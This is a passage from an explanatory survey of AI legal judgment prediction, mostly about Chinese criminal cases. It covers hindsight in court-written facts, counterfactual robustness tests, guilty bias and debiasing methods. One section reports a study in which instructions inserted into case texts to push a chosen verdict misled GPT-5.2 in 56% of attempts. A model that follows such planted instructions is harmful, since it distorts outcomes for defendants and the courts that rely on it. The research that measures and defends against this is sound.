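Replacing the court's facts with predicted ones lowered scores by 2.3 points on average and by about four points for the two best models. Liu and colleagues emphasise that predicting the facts first closes 38.5% of the gap in scores between models given the evidence and models given the court's facts, but that is only 1.4 points, or about 23 claims. All the models were weak, and answering "fully supported" every time would have been right for 38.7% of the claims.

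These losses probably understate the effect of hindsight. Liu and colleagues also took the evidence from published judgments, so the models received the court's summary of each item instead of the original contract or recording. The dataset has no criminal cases, where the evidence is often testimony rather than documents. The models date from 2024. The best current LLMs might do better with raw evidence, but they might also gain more from the court's facts, as the stronger models did here.

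In one of the lease disputes, the landlord claimed 142,082 yuan and submitted evidence that the tenant was still occupying the property on 7 July 2023. The tenant submitted a closure notice and chat messages to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and awarded 35,752 yuan. A model given the court's facts does not have to choose between the two dates, as a model working from the evidence would.

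When both sides had evidence, the LLMs weighed the conflict badly and tended to favour the side whose evidence came last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 1.8% of these cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. The courts had rejected every claim in 17.2% of them. In a criminal case, a similar error could make the predicted verdict depend on the order of the evidence in the file.

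### Following a case from hearing to hearing

Another way to avoid hindsight is to predict each step of a case from the steps before it. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, did this with 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. The median case has seven hearings, and the clerk records each one as it happens. The model uses these notes, the charges, the defendant's record and some personal details to predict which of 20 events will happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea, a refusal of charges or a jail sentence.

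The model's micro-F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for random guesses based on how common each event is. It did best on routine steps and much worse on those that matter most to a defendant, with an F1 of 0.99 for a first appearance, 0.37 for a guilty plea and 0.34 for a sentence that includes jail. Even these scores overstate how well it would do in practice, because the researchers gave it the number of events at each hearing, which nobody would know in advance.

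Unlike CAIL2018, this data includes cases that ended when prosecutors refused the charges. However, clerks sometimes enter notes under the wrong case number, and the search patterns that extract the events may miss unusual wording.

A much larger study of US civil cases shows how uncertain forecasts can be when the text does not include the result. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used 102,721 cases and made a new forecast after each filing, excluding the document that recorded the result and everything after it. The model, trained on older cases and tested on newer ones, chose correctly between a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement 61% of the time, against 45% for always guessing a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right in at least 95% of cases, but only about one document in twenty produced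 a probability that high. Once the researchers allowed for the length of the case, the forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew.

Civil cases that often settle are a poor guide to Chinese criminal trials, where almost every defendant is convicted, but the same study design could work there. Chinese procuratorates publish some indictments, and Lu and colleagues have collected them. Researchers could pair each indictment with the later judgment and test whether a model trained on CAIL2018 still predicts the right charge and term from the indictment. An indictment gives only the prosecution's side, but the prosecutor writes it before the court rules.

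### Where settled facts are enough

Defenders of the usual method can reply that many legal tasks, most clearly search, don't require a forecast. The Council of Europe's *Semantic categorisation of judicial decisions in the case law databases with recommendations* lists finding decisions, ranking them by relevance and comparing them by topic among the benefits of classifying them. The case search that Yang and colleagues built into LegalEvolver compares fact descriptions and returns similar cases with their law articles, charges and prison terms. Hindsight in the fact descriptions does little harm when the stored cases are all decided, although a lawyer who searches with a client's account may get worse matches than one who searches with a court's.

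Classification can also help check past decisions. If a model predicts a year in prison and the court imposed five, someone should probably reread the judgment. In a domestic abuse case from Rosen and Culotta's data, their model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court made no such order. According to the clerk's note, the court had received no information about the victim. Court observers could use such a case to press for better handling of police information.

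This kind of check can find an unusual sentence or a charge that doesn't fit the stated facts, but it can't find a mistake in the facts themselves. If the judge wrongly believed Ma, the judgment would still describe a punch, and the model would predict that Sun was guilty of intentional injury.

Teaching is a third use. Law students also practise on settled facts, and a program could give them a fact description and compare their choice of article with the court's. Medvedeva and colleagues add that, because the result is already known, a classifier is useful mainly if it shows which facts or phrases led to its answer.

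People who need an answer before the judgment have only the conflicting accounts, so a model's score on CAIL2018 doesn't tell them how often the model would be right. Sun might ask whether to plead guilty, his lawyer whether the defence claim will succeed, and a prosecutor whether to charge him at all. The organisers of the 2018 challenge hoped to help people who don't know the law, and most of those people would be in Sun's position.

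When a judge has already written the findings and wants a suggested sentence, the model gets the kind of text it was trained on. But the judge's choice of words has by then determined much of the answer, so a suggestion based on those words is not an independent second opinion.

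## Whether models apply the law or match wording

A model can predict the right charge for a bad reason. Suppose a man grabs a woman's handbag in the street and runs. Under Article 267 of China's Criminal Law, this is forcible seizure, normally punished with up to three years in prison. If he had armed himself for the purpose, the same article requires the court to convict him of robbery, which carries at least three years. A model could predict robbery because the facts meet that condition, or because the word "knife" is common in the robbery cases it was trained on. Both methods usually give the same answer on ordinary test cases, so accuracy doesn't show which one a model uses.

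Changing one detail of a case can show whether a model applies the law or matches wording. If a man grabs a handbag, the correct charge is forcible seizure, but if he had brought a baton, it is robbery. A model that applies the rule will change its answer when the baton is added, while a model that relies on the word "knife" to predict robbery probably won't. An edited copy like this is called a counterfactual case. Edits that shouldn't change the charge are also useful. If replacing "grabbed" with "snatched" changes the prediction, the model is reacting to wording.

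Researchers use the same method to study guilty verdicts and to see whether a defendant's personal details affect the result. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses matched cases to study guilty verdicts.

### Knives and batons

An, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested five models in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*: TopJudge, BERT, Lawformer, BiLSTM and FewShot. They trained the models on CAIL2018 cases and some of the 462 cases of innocent people they had found in prosecutors' published non-prosecution decisions. The models predicted the charge correctly in 82% to 91% of cases.

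The test's standard was the Four Elements Theory, which nearly all Chinese criminal judges use, according to An and colleagues. A crime needs a subject (someone who can bear criminal responsibility), an object (the interest that the law protects, such as property), conduct, and a mental state (intent or negligence). Someone who picks up a dropped wallet on a bus and tries to return it is not a thief, because the intent to keep it is missing. An and colleagues concluded that a trustworthy model should identify which parts of a text concern these elements, detect when a change in one element turns one crime into another, and predict innocence when an element is missing.

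The models recognised the elements well. Law graduates labelled the sentences of 685 cases by element, and a simple classifier could recover these labels from each model's internal representations far better than chance. But a BERT never trained on charges did slightly better than one that had been. For corruption cases, its F1 was 67.0, against 62.0 for the trained version and 25.5 for random guessing.

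An and colleagues blame shortcuts that the models learned in training. Misappropriation of funds usually requires that the money was not returned for more than three months, so the phrase "did not pay back the money" often describes the crime itself. In one case, though, the phrase referred to the defendant's failure to repay after the investigation had begun, when the crime was already complete. Lawformer still linked it to the criminal conduct.

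For the counterfactual cases, the researchers took 200 cases for each pair of similar crimes and added one detail that should change the charge. Forcible seizure becomes robbery if the offender is armed, and theft becomes robbery if the thief uses violence to get away. A fatal traffic accident becomes negligent homicide if the road was not open to public traffic. The table shows how often each model wrongly kept the original charge:

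| Model | Seizure, with a knife | Seizure, with a baton | Theft, pursuers hurt with a switchblade | Theft, guards pepper-sprayed | Accident on a road closed for construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 45.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 63.5% | 89.5% |
| FewShot | 91.0% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| BiLSTM | 83.0% | 82.5% | 47.0% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 88.0% | 26.0% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
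| Lawformer | 48.0% | 84.0% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 97.5% |

The clearest example is BERT, which almost always changed its answer for a knife and almost never for a baton, although the same rule covers both. The gap of more than 70 points is too large to be explained by legal doubt over whether a particular baton counts as a weapon. BERT seems to have learned to associate knives with robbery without learning the rule about weapons. With the closed road, even the best model missed the change about four times in five.

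To test the third requirement, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element of the crime and expected the models to predict innocence. The models still predicted the same crime in 57% to 71% of cases with the conduct removed, and in 77% to 92% with the subject removed. The second result is easier to excuse because a court that has already established that the defendant is an adult may hardly mention it, so deleting the sentence makes the text less complete without making the defendant innocent. Predicting theft from a text that no longer describes anyone taking anything is harder to defend.

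### Current LLMs on the same kind of test

LLMs are trained on far more legal text than BERT, so they might be expected to rely less on matching wording. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 8,000 short Chinese criminal cases, edited in two ways. Some edits changed a decisive fact, such as intent or the amount of money. Others added material that should have no effect, such as an irrelevant expert opinion, an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict.

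When the law required a change, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 out of 1 for naming the right statutes. It did much worse when nothing should have changed. The misleading additions succeeded in 56% of attempts, and the list of statutes stayed exactly the same in only 6% of cases. The 6% figure is a harsh measure because adding or dropping one general article counts as a change, but being misled in 56% of attempts is still poor performance.

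The same researchers built LexGuard, a system that makes GPT-5.2 apply the elements more explicitly. An LLM first translates the statutes into formal conditions. One LLM agent then searches for facts that support liability, and another searches for missing elements and exceptions. A solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) determines which statutes apply. In the handbag case, the robbery rule would apply only if the agents had recorded a weapon.

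With the solver, the score for the right statutes rose to 0.77, and the success rate of the misleading additions fell to 50%. The rate probably didn't fall further because LLMs still extract the facts that the solver checks. Chen, Cai and colleagues also report that LexGuard chose exactly the right statutes among similar ones in 88.71% of cases, against 58.57% for GPT-5.2 alone. This comparison may be unfair because the two systems may not have answered the same questions. LexGuard's percentages are consistent with a test of 62 cases, and GPT-5.2's with one of 391.

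### When the law itself changes

A model trained on old judgments also learns law that has since changed. The Eleventh Amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021, changed the punishment for misappropriating a company's funds under Article 272. Before then, a person who took a "large" amount and did not return it faced three to ten years in prison. The same person now faces at most three years, and those who return the money before prosecutors bring charges may receive a reduced punishment.

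If an employee took 140,000 yuan and never paid it back, a model trained on CAIL2018 would probably predict a sentence of four or five years. The dataset contains only undated judgments from before the amendment, in which unreturned money in such cases is associated with terms of three years or more, so the model would have learned the old law correctly. But a court can no longer impose four or five years for that amount unless other facts raise the range, even if the employee took the money in 2019, because Chinese courts use the newer law when it is more lenient.

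The amendment also created new crimes, such as throwing objects from a building. Courts had sometimes punished this as endangering public security, which carries at least three years in prison, while the new crime carries at most one. A classifier limited to the 202 charges in CAIL2018 can't predict the new charge.

In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how five leading models respond to changes in law articles. They divided the articles into six parts: who commits the crime, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the mental conditions and the sentence. They then widened or narrowed an article's scope, added or removed a condition, or changed the sentence, which gave 31 types of revision.

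No court has decided cases under an invented revision, so there are no labels to compare the predictions with. Han and colleagues instead checked whether predictions changed in the direction that logically follows from the revision. For example, if a revision raises the minimum sentence for a crime from three years to five, a prediction of four years can no longer be right.

The models were reliable when a revision should leave the outcome unchanged but struggled when it should change the outcome. A model that ignored the revision would show the same pattern. LLMs adapted better than the other models only when the revision changed the sentence, perhaps because a new number is easy to copy. All the models also did worse when the facts expressed a change indirectly instead of naming it, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of keyword matching.

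A classifier predictably fails when the law changes, because it stores the law only in its trained weights and has to be retrained after every amendment. An LLM can be given the new article in its prompt, but *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwanese law, summarizes LawShift as finding that models still fall back on outdated concepts from their training data.

Most legal benchmarks would not reveal this. *NitiBench+* (2026) presents a Thai benchmark and reviews 53 others from 19 jurisdictions. Of those, 44 cite statutes in their answers, but only nine record which version of the statute applies, and none of them grades a model on using the right version.

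### Finding the mistake in a judgment

A model that can apply the law should also be able to detect when a court has misapplied it. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some altered to contain an error in the charge, the prison term or the fine. The model must determine whether a judgment contains an error, identify its type and correct it.

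In one case, the court sentenced a bank account holder to six months for helping to launder money, after he had surrendered voluntarily. The altered version deletes the surrender from the court's reasoning and raises the sentence to four years and seven months.

The table shows the macro-F1 of some of the 14 LLMs:

| Model | Finding an error | Classifying it | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88.0 | 94.5 | 64.4 |
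| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 83.1 | 90.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 44.7 |
| Farui-Plus, a legal model | 47.3 | 63.7 | 41.3 |
| LawLLM-7B, a legal model | 25.0 | 34.2 | 31.2 |

The models were better at finding errors than at correcting them, as one would expect if they recognise unusual judgments better than they apply the rules. The legal models' low scores are more surprising. Their smaller size doesn't fully explain the scores, since general models of similar size did better.

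Finding errors may also be easier here than in practice, because the alterations can leave clues in the text. To create some of the errors, Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning and result with those of a similar case. In one example, a drunk taxi driver punched a police officer while having his blood taken, and the altered judgment leaves out the crime of obstructing an officer. It also mentions revoking an earlier probation, which appears nowhere in the facts, so a model could flag the judgment without knowing any criminal law.

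Another experiment with Qwen3-Max supports this suspicion. The model spotted altered results with 97.1% accuracy when it also had the original court's correct reasoning, which it could compare with the result. Adding the full text of the relevant law articles lowered accuracy to 95.8%, though it should have made applying the law easier.

The number of false alarms matters most to a prosecutor reviewing old judgments. The published scores imply that about one test judgment in five contained an error, that Qwen3-Max caught about 86% of them, and that about three quarters of its warnings were right. Errors are probably much rarer in practice. If only 2% of judgments were wrong, and the model caught errors and flagged correct judgments at the same rates, only about one warning in five would be right.

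Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on 150 judgments. The humans were better at correcting errors (70.1 against 53.8) but almost equal at finding them (49.5 against 48.5). The scores for finding errors may be close to the maximum possible. If all 150 judgments contained errors, macro-F1 would average in a zero for the missing category of correct judgments and could not exceed 50.

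Li and colleagues also tested three older models, trained on CAIL2018, on their cases. TopJudge predicted charges more accurately on these cases than on its own test set (90.3% against 71.6%), but its macro-F1 fell from 67.3 to 43.4. LADAN's macro-F1 fell from 81.9 to 52.4, while NeurJudge's rose slightly, from 80.6 to 84.3. NeurJudge's separate treatment of sentencing circumstances may have helped, but one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

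Real appeals are harder to judge than planted errors. *AppealCase* (2025) pairs 10,000 Chinese civil judgments with the decisions on appeal. All 20 models it tested had an average F1 below 50% when predicting whether the higher court would reverse the result. Appeals can turn on new evidence or on a disagreement between judges, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model misunderstands the law.

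### Tying the prediction to causes

If models learn the wrong connections, researchers can try to tell them which connections count. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The system builds and uses the graph in five steps:

1. A keyword program picks out candidate words from the case facts. An LLM removes those with no legal meaning, such as names and dates, and the program groups words with similar meanings, such as "steal" and "pilfer".
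2. A statistical algorithm looks at which factors and charges occur together and draws a graph. Many directions remain uncertain, because if "forgery" and "acquisition" tend to appear together, the counts may fit an arrow either way.
3. The LLM, supplied with legal texts, chooses the direction of the arrows that the algorithm left completely open, or says that there is no direct link. The system keeps some probability for the other options and draws several possible graphs.
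4. For each graph, the program estimates how much a factor raises the probability of a charge, by comparing otherwise similar cases with and without the factor. It then averages the results, giving more weight to graphs that fit the data better.
5. A language model learns to predict the charge. Its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, are pushed towards the estimated causal strengths.

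The last step adds a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = prediction error + λ × Σ(aᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attention on word i, gᵢ is the causal strength of that word's factor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the handbag case, "baton" should get a high g for robbery if the graph links weapons to that crime.

On 30,183 CAIL2018 cases from five groups of similar charges, the system predicted 89.31% correctly. BERT with an added layer reached 88.81% and plain BERT 88.45%, so the gain is less than one percentage point. Without causal attention, the system's accuracy fell to 86.19%, below plain BERT, so much of the benefit of causal attention is in making up for a weaker starting model. The method seems most useful with little data, reaching 71.95% with only 1% of the training cases.

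The LLM's assumptions shape the graph when it selects which words are legal factors and when it sets the direction of uncertain arrows. Accuracy was 87.31% with keyword extraction alone and 87.89% without the legal texts. The LLM's arrows also worked better than the same number of random ones, so its choices contain useful information, but that information may come from the same kind of court judgments, including their misleading patterns. Liang and colleagues also tested the graph by adding random factors and replacing real ones with noise. The estimates behaved as they should, but an estimate can be stable even when it relies on a legally wrong arrow.

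A more basic problem is that Liang and colleagues forbid any arrow in the graph from a charge to a fact, on the principle that facts determine judgments. This is right for the events themselves, but not for the wording of a court's fact description. The graph would treat a word such as "defrauded" as a cause of the charge, even though the charge also influences the court's choice of that word.

Liang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test their model on cases with a single detail changed, so it isn't clear whether it would handle the baton any better than BERT did.

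### What attention maps and written reasons show

Developers often offer an explanation with a prediction. For a classifier, this may be an attention map, which highlights the words with the highest weights. The map is weak evidence of which words the model relied on, even when it looks convincing. Before computing the weights, the model mixes information from the whole passage into its representation of each word, so a high weight on "knife" in a robbery case can also reflect other words. The map is even weaker evidence in Liang and colleagues' system, because training pushes the weights towards the causal graph. The highlighted words therefore partly show what the researchers wanted the model to use.

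Examining a model's internal numbers also gives limited evidence of whether it applies the law. An and colleagues could recover the elements of the crime from these numbers, and they took this to mean that their models could select what matters. But the same models mostly failed to change the charge when an element changed, so information can be present in a model without affecting its answer.

LLMs write their reasons in ordinary language, which makes them easier to check against the law but no better as a record of what produced the answer. Training can encourage models to write reasons to fit a known verdict. In Kang and colleagues' JPO, for example, small models learn to imitate the reasoning of an LLM that already had the court's result. A model trained this way may write a good justification for a verdict it reached by matching words.

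Judges may also decide first and find reasons afterwards, but a higher court can examine whether those reasons support the result. A lawyer can check an LLM's reasons the same way and has good grounds to reject the prediction if they don't support it. Passing this check shows only that the result can be defended.

To test whether a model relied on a stated reason, a user has to change the fact it names. If an LLM predicts robbery "because the defendant carried a baton", the user can delete the mention of the baton and ask again. If the answer is still robbery, something else in the text was producing it. The user should also repeat the original question a few times, because an LLM's answers can vary by chance. LexGuard makes part of this check unnecessary, since its solver uses the conditions listed in its explanation. A user would still have to compare the recorded facts with the case file,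 because an LLM extracted them.

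## Why models rarely find anyone not guilty

When An and colleagues deleted the criminal conduct from case descriptions, their models still predicted the same crime most of the time. Researchers use the term "guilty bias" for this tendency to predict a charge that the given facts don't establish. The main cause is that the models are trained on court judgments, and Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try.

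### How rare acquittals are

The American human rights organisation Dui Hua has compiled the number of acquittals from the China Law Yearbook, an official publication, and Dui Hua later extended the series to 2022:

| Year | People acquitted | Share of defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6,617 | about 1.0% |
| 2005 | 2,162 | 0.26% |
| 2010 | 999 | just under 0.1% |
| 2013 | 825 | 0.07% |
| 2022 | 631 | 0.044% |

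The acquittal rate has not risen above 0.1% since 2010. The table also includes private prosecutions, in which a victim takes a minor case, such as slander, directly to court. These produce a large part of the acquittals, 302 out of 819 in 2018 according to Caixin's *Top Chinese Court Reveals 819 Defendants Were Found Not Guilty Nationwide* (2019). The rate is lower in cases that prosecutors brought. Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) reports that in 2024 courts acquitted 418 people in such cases or found them not criminally liable, 0.03% of the total.

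Some published acquittal rates mix public and private prosecutions. China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China (2018- 2023)* (2023) divides 4,772 acquittals by the 8.273 million people whom procuratorates prosecuted. But 2,097 of those acquittals came from private prosecutions, which the 8.273 million doesn't include. Without those acquittals, the rate is 0.032%.

Suppose prosecutors bring 10,000 people to trial and the courts acquit three. A program that always answers "guilty" is right 9,997 times, an accuracy of 99.97%. A program that recognises all three acquittals but wrongly clears ten guilty people has a lower accuracy, 99.90%. Two other measures show the difference:

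- false guilty rate = not-guilty cases labelled guilty / all not-guilty cases
- false not-guilty rate = guilty cases labelled not guilty / all guilty cases

The program that always predicts "guilty" has a false guilty rate of 100% and a false not-guilty rate of zero. The other program has a false guilty rate of zero and a false not-guilty rate of 0.1%.

CAIL2018 has no not-guilty label, so nobody can calculate a false guilty rate on it. Every case has at least one charge, so training never rewards a classifier for predicting none. Keeping the acquittals would not have helped much, because at the 2013 rate of 0.07% there would be about 1,900 among 2.7 million cases. The organisers also removed the general articles on self-defence and mental illness from the labels.

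### Where the weak cases go

Most people with a good defence leave the process before trial. Procuratorates received 1.75 million people for a decision on prosecution in 2025, according to Shan (2026) in the Procuratorate Daily, and prosecuted 1.404 million, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's work report of March 2026. The difference of about 346,000 is only a rough guide to the number of non-prosecution decisions, because some cases carry over into the next year and prosecutors send others back to the police, but it is several hundred times the yearly number of acquittals. Procuratorates also declined to arrest or prosecute 339 people in 2025 because they had acted in justifiable defence, according to Huanqiu's summary of the work report, and few of those cases would produce a judgment.

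Careful screening by prosecutors would by itself lead to a low acquittal rate, but other reasons are less reassuring. For decades, appraisals of prosecutors emphasised figures such as conviction rates, according to *How to Evaluate Prosecutors?* (Chan and Wu, 2024), which describes a reform that began in 2020. Dui Hua describes an unspoken rule that prosecutors can withdraw an indictment when the evidence is weak, which spares them an acquittal. The Supreme People's Procuratorate reports the two outcomes together, and the number of people who were acquitted or had their prosecutions withdrawn fell by 13.6% in 2025 (*Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances*, 2026).

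Caixin's 2025 article also cites the law firm Shangquan on a practice called "leaving some room", in which a judge who thinks the evidence is insufficient convicts anyway, gives a lighter sentence and expects the defendant to appeal. In a dataset, such a case looks like an ordinary conviction with a short prison term. A model trained on these cases learns that weak evidence leads to a milder sentence, when it should lead to an acquittal.

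A verdict can also be wrong. In 2018 a court in Anhui province retried five men surnamed Zhou who had been convicted of murder in 1999, and overturned the convictions because the evidence was insufficient and the witness statements were dubious. Such corrections are rare and becoming rarer. Retrials exonerated 116 people in 2021 and 39 in 2025, according to Caixin's *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026). An acquittal doesn't prove innocence either, since a court must acquit a defendant who committed the crime if the prosecution can't prove it. The false guilty rate, like accuracy, therefore only compares a model's predictions with the courts' verdicts.

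### Three questions before a conviction

One way to make a model consider innocence is to ask about it directly. German criminal law theory divides the question of guilt into three stages:

1. **Offence:** Does the conduct meet the legal definition of the crime?
2. **Unlawfulness:** Did anything justify it, such as self-defence, or necessity (causing harm to avert a greater danger)?
3. **Culpability:** Was the person old enough and mentally able to bear responsibility?

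Under the three-stage test, the prosecution must succeed at every stage to win a conviction. According to *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), judges in China, Germany and Japan use this test, but An and colleagues wrote that nearly all Chinese criminal judges use the Four Elements Theory instead. The two approaches should usually lead to the same verdict, but the three stages are easier to turn into separate questions for a model, and they include a step for self-defence alone.

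Zhang and colleagues used the test to build LJPIV, a dataset in which half of the cases are not guilty. They took convictions from existing Chinese datasets, including CAIL2018, and had an LLM rewrite them so that they failed one stage. In a logging case, for example, the LLM reduced the timber felled to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 the crime requires. In another case it added an attack, so that the defendant injured someone in self-defence. Five legal annotators then checked random samples over five rounds and corrected the errors they found, such as an LLM treating a fracture as a minor injury.

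Three Chinese legal LLMs had to name the right charge or answer "not guilty" in 560 cases from CAIL2018. Their F1 scores were 0.295, 0.207 and 0.180. The best of them, DISC-LawLLM, named the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases but was wrong in every not-guilty case. It named a crime for the man who felled 3 cubic metres of timber and for the man who defended himself.

Simple changes made a general model much more accurate. Qwen2-7B was right in 30% of cases when the researchers asked only for the charge, and in 51% when they asked about each of the three stages. After further training on 1,120 LJPIV cases, it reached 87%. On 500 cases from another source, the trained model had an accuracy of 68% but an F1 of only 0.24. Accuracy is probably higher than F1 because half of the cases share the label "not guilty", so a model can get a high accuracy by recognising the rewritten cases even if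 it often names the wrong crime in the others.

Some of LJPIV's labels may also be legally wrong. For the third stage, Zhang and colleagues sometimes described the defendant as deaf, mute or blind and counted this as a reason for acquittal. Article 19 of the Criminal Law allows a lighter punishment, or none, for offenders who are blind or both deaf and mute, but it doesn't make them not guilty.

### Adding a defence lawyer

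Rewritten cases can be easy to spot. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) includes an example in which a man chokes his wife, supposedly to stop her from jumping off a building. He continues until she stops moving, then locks the door and leaves. She dies, and the case is labeled "not guilty". A model trained on such cases may learn to acquit when it finds an implausible excuse.

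Jeong and Lee therefore collected real acquittals from South Korea. Their dataset has 3,412 first-instance judgments, with 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. Most of the acquittals (1,464) are for failure to establish the offence, often because of insufficient proof. Another 431 rest on a justification and 226 on a lack of culpability. They found the cases with keyword searches, and a police investigator checked which of these grounds applied to each acquittal.

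The OBJECTION system uses one LLM in two roles, judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three stages, the judge gives a first opinion, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge considers that argument and decides again. If the defence wins at any stage, the process stops with an acquittal.

In one Korean case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and stabbed him, causing minor wounds. Someone took the knife away. The defendant pinned the attacker to the floor with a knee on his neck and called the police twice. The man died of asphyxiation after about ten minutes in this position. The judge model's first answer was excessive defence, on the grounds that the danger had passed once the knife was gone. After the lawyer pointed out that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant was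 only holding him until the police came, the judge model changed its answer to justified defence.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The CAIL test consists of LJPIV's 560 cases.

| System | Korean cases: false guilty | Korean cases: false not-guilty | CAIL test: false guilty | CAIL test: false not-guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on LJPIV | 82.93% | 50.12% | 9.29% | 27.14% |
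| Three stages, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% | 53.21% | 3.93% |
| Debate between copies of the model | 42.95% | 5.34% | 22.14% | 27.50% |
| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% | 10.71% | 33.93% |

Jeong and Lee emphasise that the false guilty rate fell from 82.93% for the fine-tuned model to 16.69% for the model with a lawyer. But the fine-tuned model is a weak baseline on these cases, because it labelled acquitted defendants guilty more often (83%) than convicted ones (50%). Its good results on the CAIL test evidently came from features of the rewritten cases that real acquittals don't have. Comparing the other model with and without a lawyer is fairer. Adding the lawyer cut its false guilty rate by 68 percentage points but raised its false not-guilty rate by 21.

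The drawback was greater on the CAIL test. The lawyer reduced the model's errors on not-guilty cases from 149 to 30 out of 280, but increased its errors on guilty cases from 11 to 95. That trade-off is reasonable when half the defendants are not guilty. If only three in 10,000 were not guilty, which is the share that Chinese courts acquit, the lawyer would correctly clear one or two more of them and wrongly clear about 3,000 more guilty people. Courts probably acquit fewer people than they should, but the true share of not-guilty defendants would have to be far higher for the trade-off to be reasonable.

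Jeong and Lee defend the trade-off by arguing that a false conviction, unlike a false acquittal, is irreversible. They also built a milder lawyer, which shows that a user can adjust the balance. It lowered the false guilty rate on CAIL only to 31%, and it still labeled 59% of the Korean acquittals guilty.

Some of the improvement may come from a flaw in the model. OBJECTION wrongly cleared 404 convicted defendants in the Korean data, 370 of them at the offence stage. For about 68% of those 370, the model generated reasoning that the conduct met the definition of the crime but then answered "no". The same error with an innocent defendant would count as a correct prediction.

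The gains also depend on the model. The false guilty rate on Korean cases fell only from 59.71% to 58.46% with GPT-4.1 mini, but from 76.75% to 61.95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are from 2025 and well behind today's best. With Llama 3.1, the lawyer made the rate worse, because that model already acquitted many people, including guilty ones. When the lawyer was added to the model fine-tuned on LJPIV, it cleared 99% of the guilty defendants on the CAIL test.

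### Two versions of the same case

If a model acquits more people, it may have learned to recognise weak cases or just to output "not guilty" more often. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues built CAIL-MC, a dataset of 11,478 pairs of cases from CAIL2018. In each pair, the facts of one version establish a given charge, and the other version changes one decisive condition so that they no longer do. The model is given the facts and the charge, and must answer whether the facts establish it. It gets a pair right only if it answers yes to the first version and no to the second.

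An LLM removed wording that gave away the verdict and wrote the changed versions. Two criminal law students then separately reviewed each of the 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor decided the 1,492 on which they disagreed. These pairs were checked more thoroughly than those in LJPIV, but the cases are still artificial.

Wang and colleagues count 261 charges, but CAIL2018 has only 202, and they don't explain the difference. They may have counted parts of compound charges separately. For example, Chinese law has a compound charge of smuggling, selling, transporting and manufacturing drugs, and a judgment names only the acts that apply. They may also have used a version of the data with different charge names.

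The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 9,181 of the pairs, after which it answered 98.9% of the test cases correctly. They also tested it on 270 cases from two other datasets, each in four versions. Two versions contained enough evidence for the charge, one lacked an essential part, and one was only a sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the crime. The fine-tuned model answered "guilty" for 94% to 97% of the versions with too little evidence. GLM-4-9B, another open model, did the same after fine-tuning. Qwen did better before fine-tuning, scoring 85% on one dataset and 63% on the other.

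The same thing happened when they shortened the original CAIL2018 test cases. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-8B found the charge established:

| Version of the model | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

When given only an accusation, the fine-tuned model found every defendant guilty, and was on average slightly more confident than when it had all the facts. This is probably because the not-guilty version in many pairs contains something that clears the defendant, such as an attack or a psychiatric report. A model can therefore score almost perfectly by answering "guilty" unless it finds such a passage, which amounts to requiring defendants to prove their innocence.

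PROSE, the researchers' own method, changes a small part of the model directly instead of training all of it:

1. The program takes pairs that the model already gets right and measures how its internal numbers differ between the guilty and not-guilty versions.
2. For each pair where the model wrongly says "guilty" twice, it uses these differences to find a small shift in the internal numbers that would correct the not-guilty version. It weakens the part of the shift that would also affect correct guilty verdicts.
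3. It calculates a permanent change to the model's weights that produces these shifts and leaves other answers alone.

In the last step, the program chooses the change ΔW that minimises

|ΔW·K − T|² / n + μ|ΔW|² + Σ ωₐ|ΔW·Kₐ|² / nₐ

K holds the model's internal inputs for the n positions to correct, and T holds the shifts wanted there. The middle term keeps the change small. Each Kₐ holds inputs from a group of cases that the model already gets right, and the last term penalises any effect on those cases, weighted by ωₐ for each group. The formula has an exact solution, so the whole procedure took about an hour for Qwen on one graphics card.

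The method kept 91% of the correct guilty verdicts in the pairs it was meant to repair, but only 41% without the last term, which protects correct answers.

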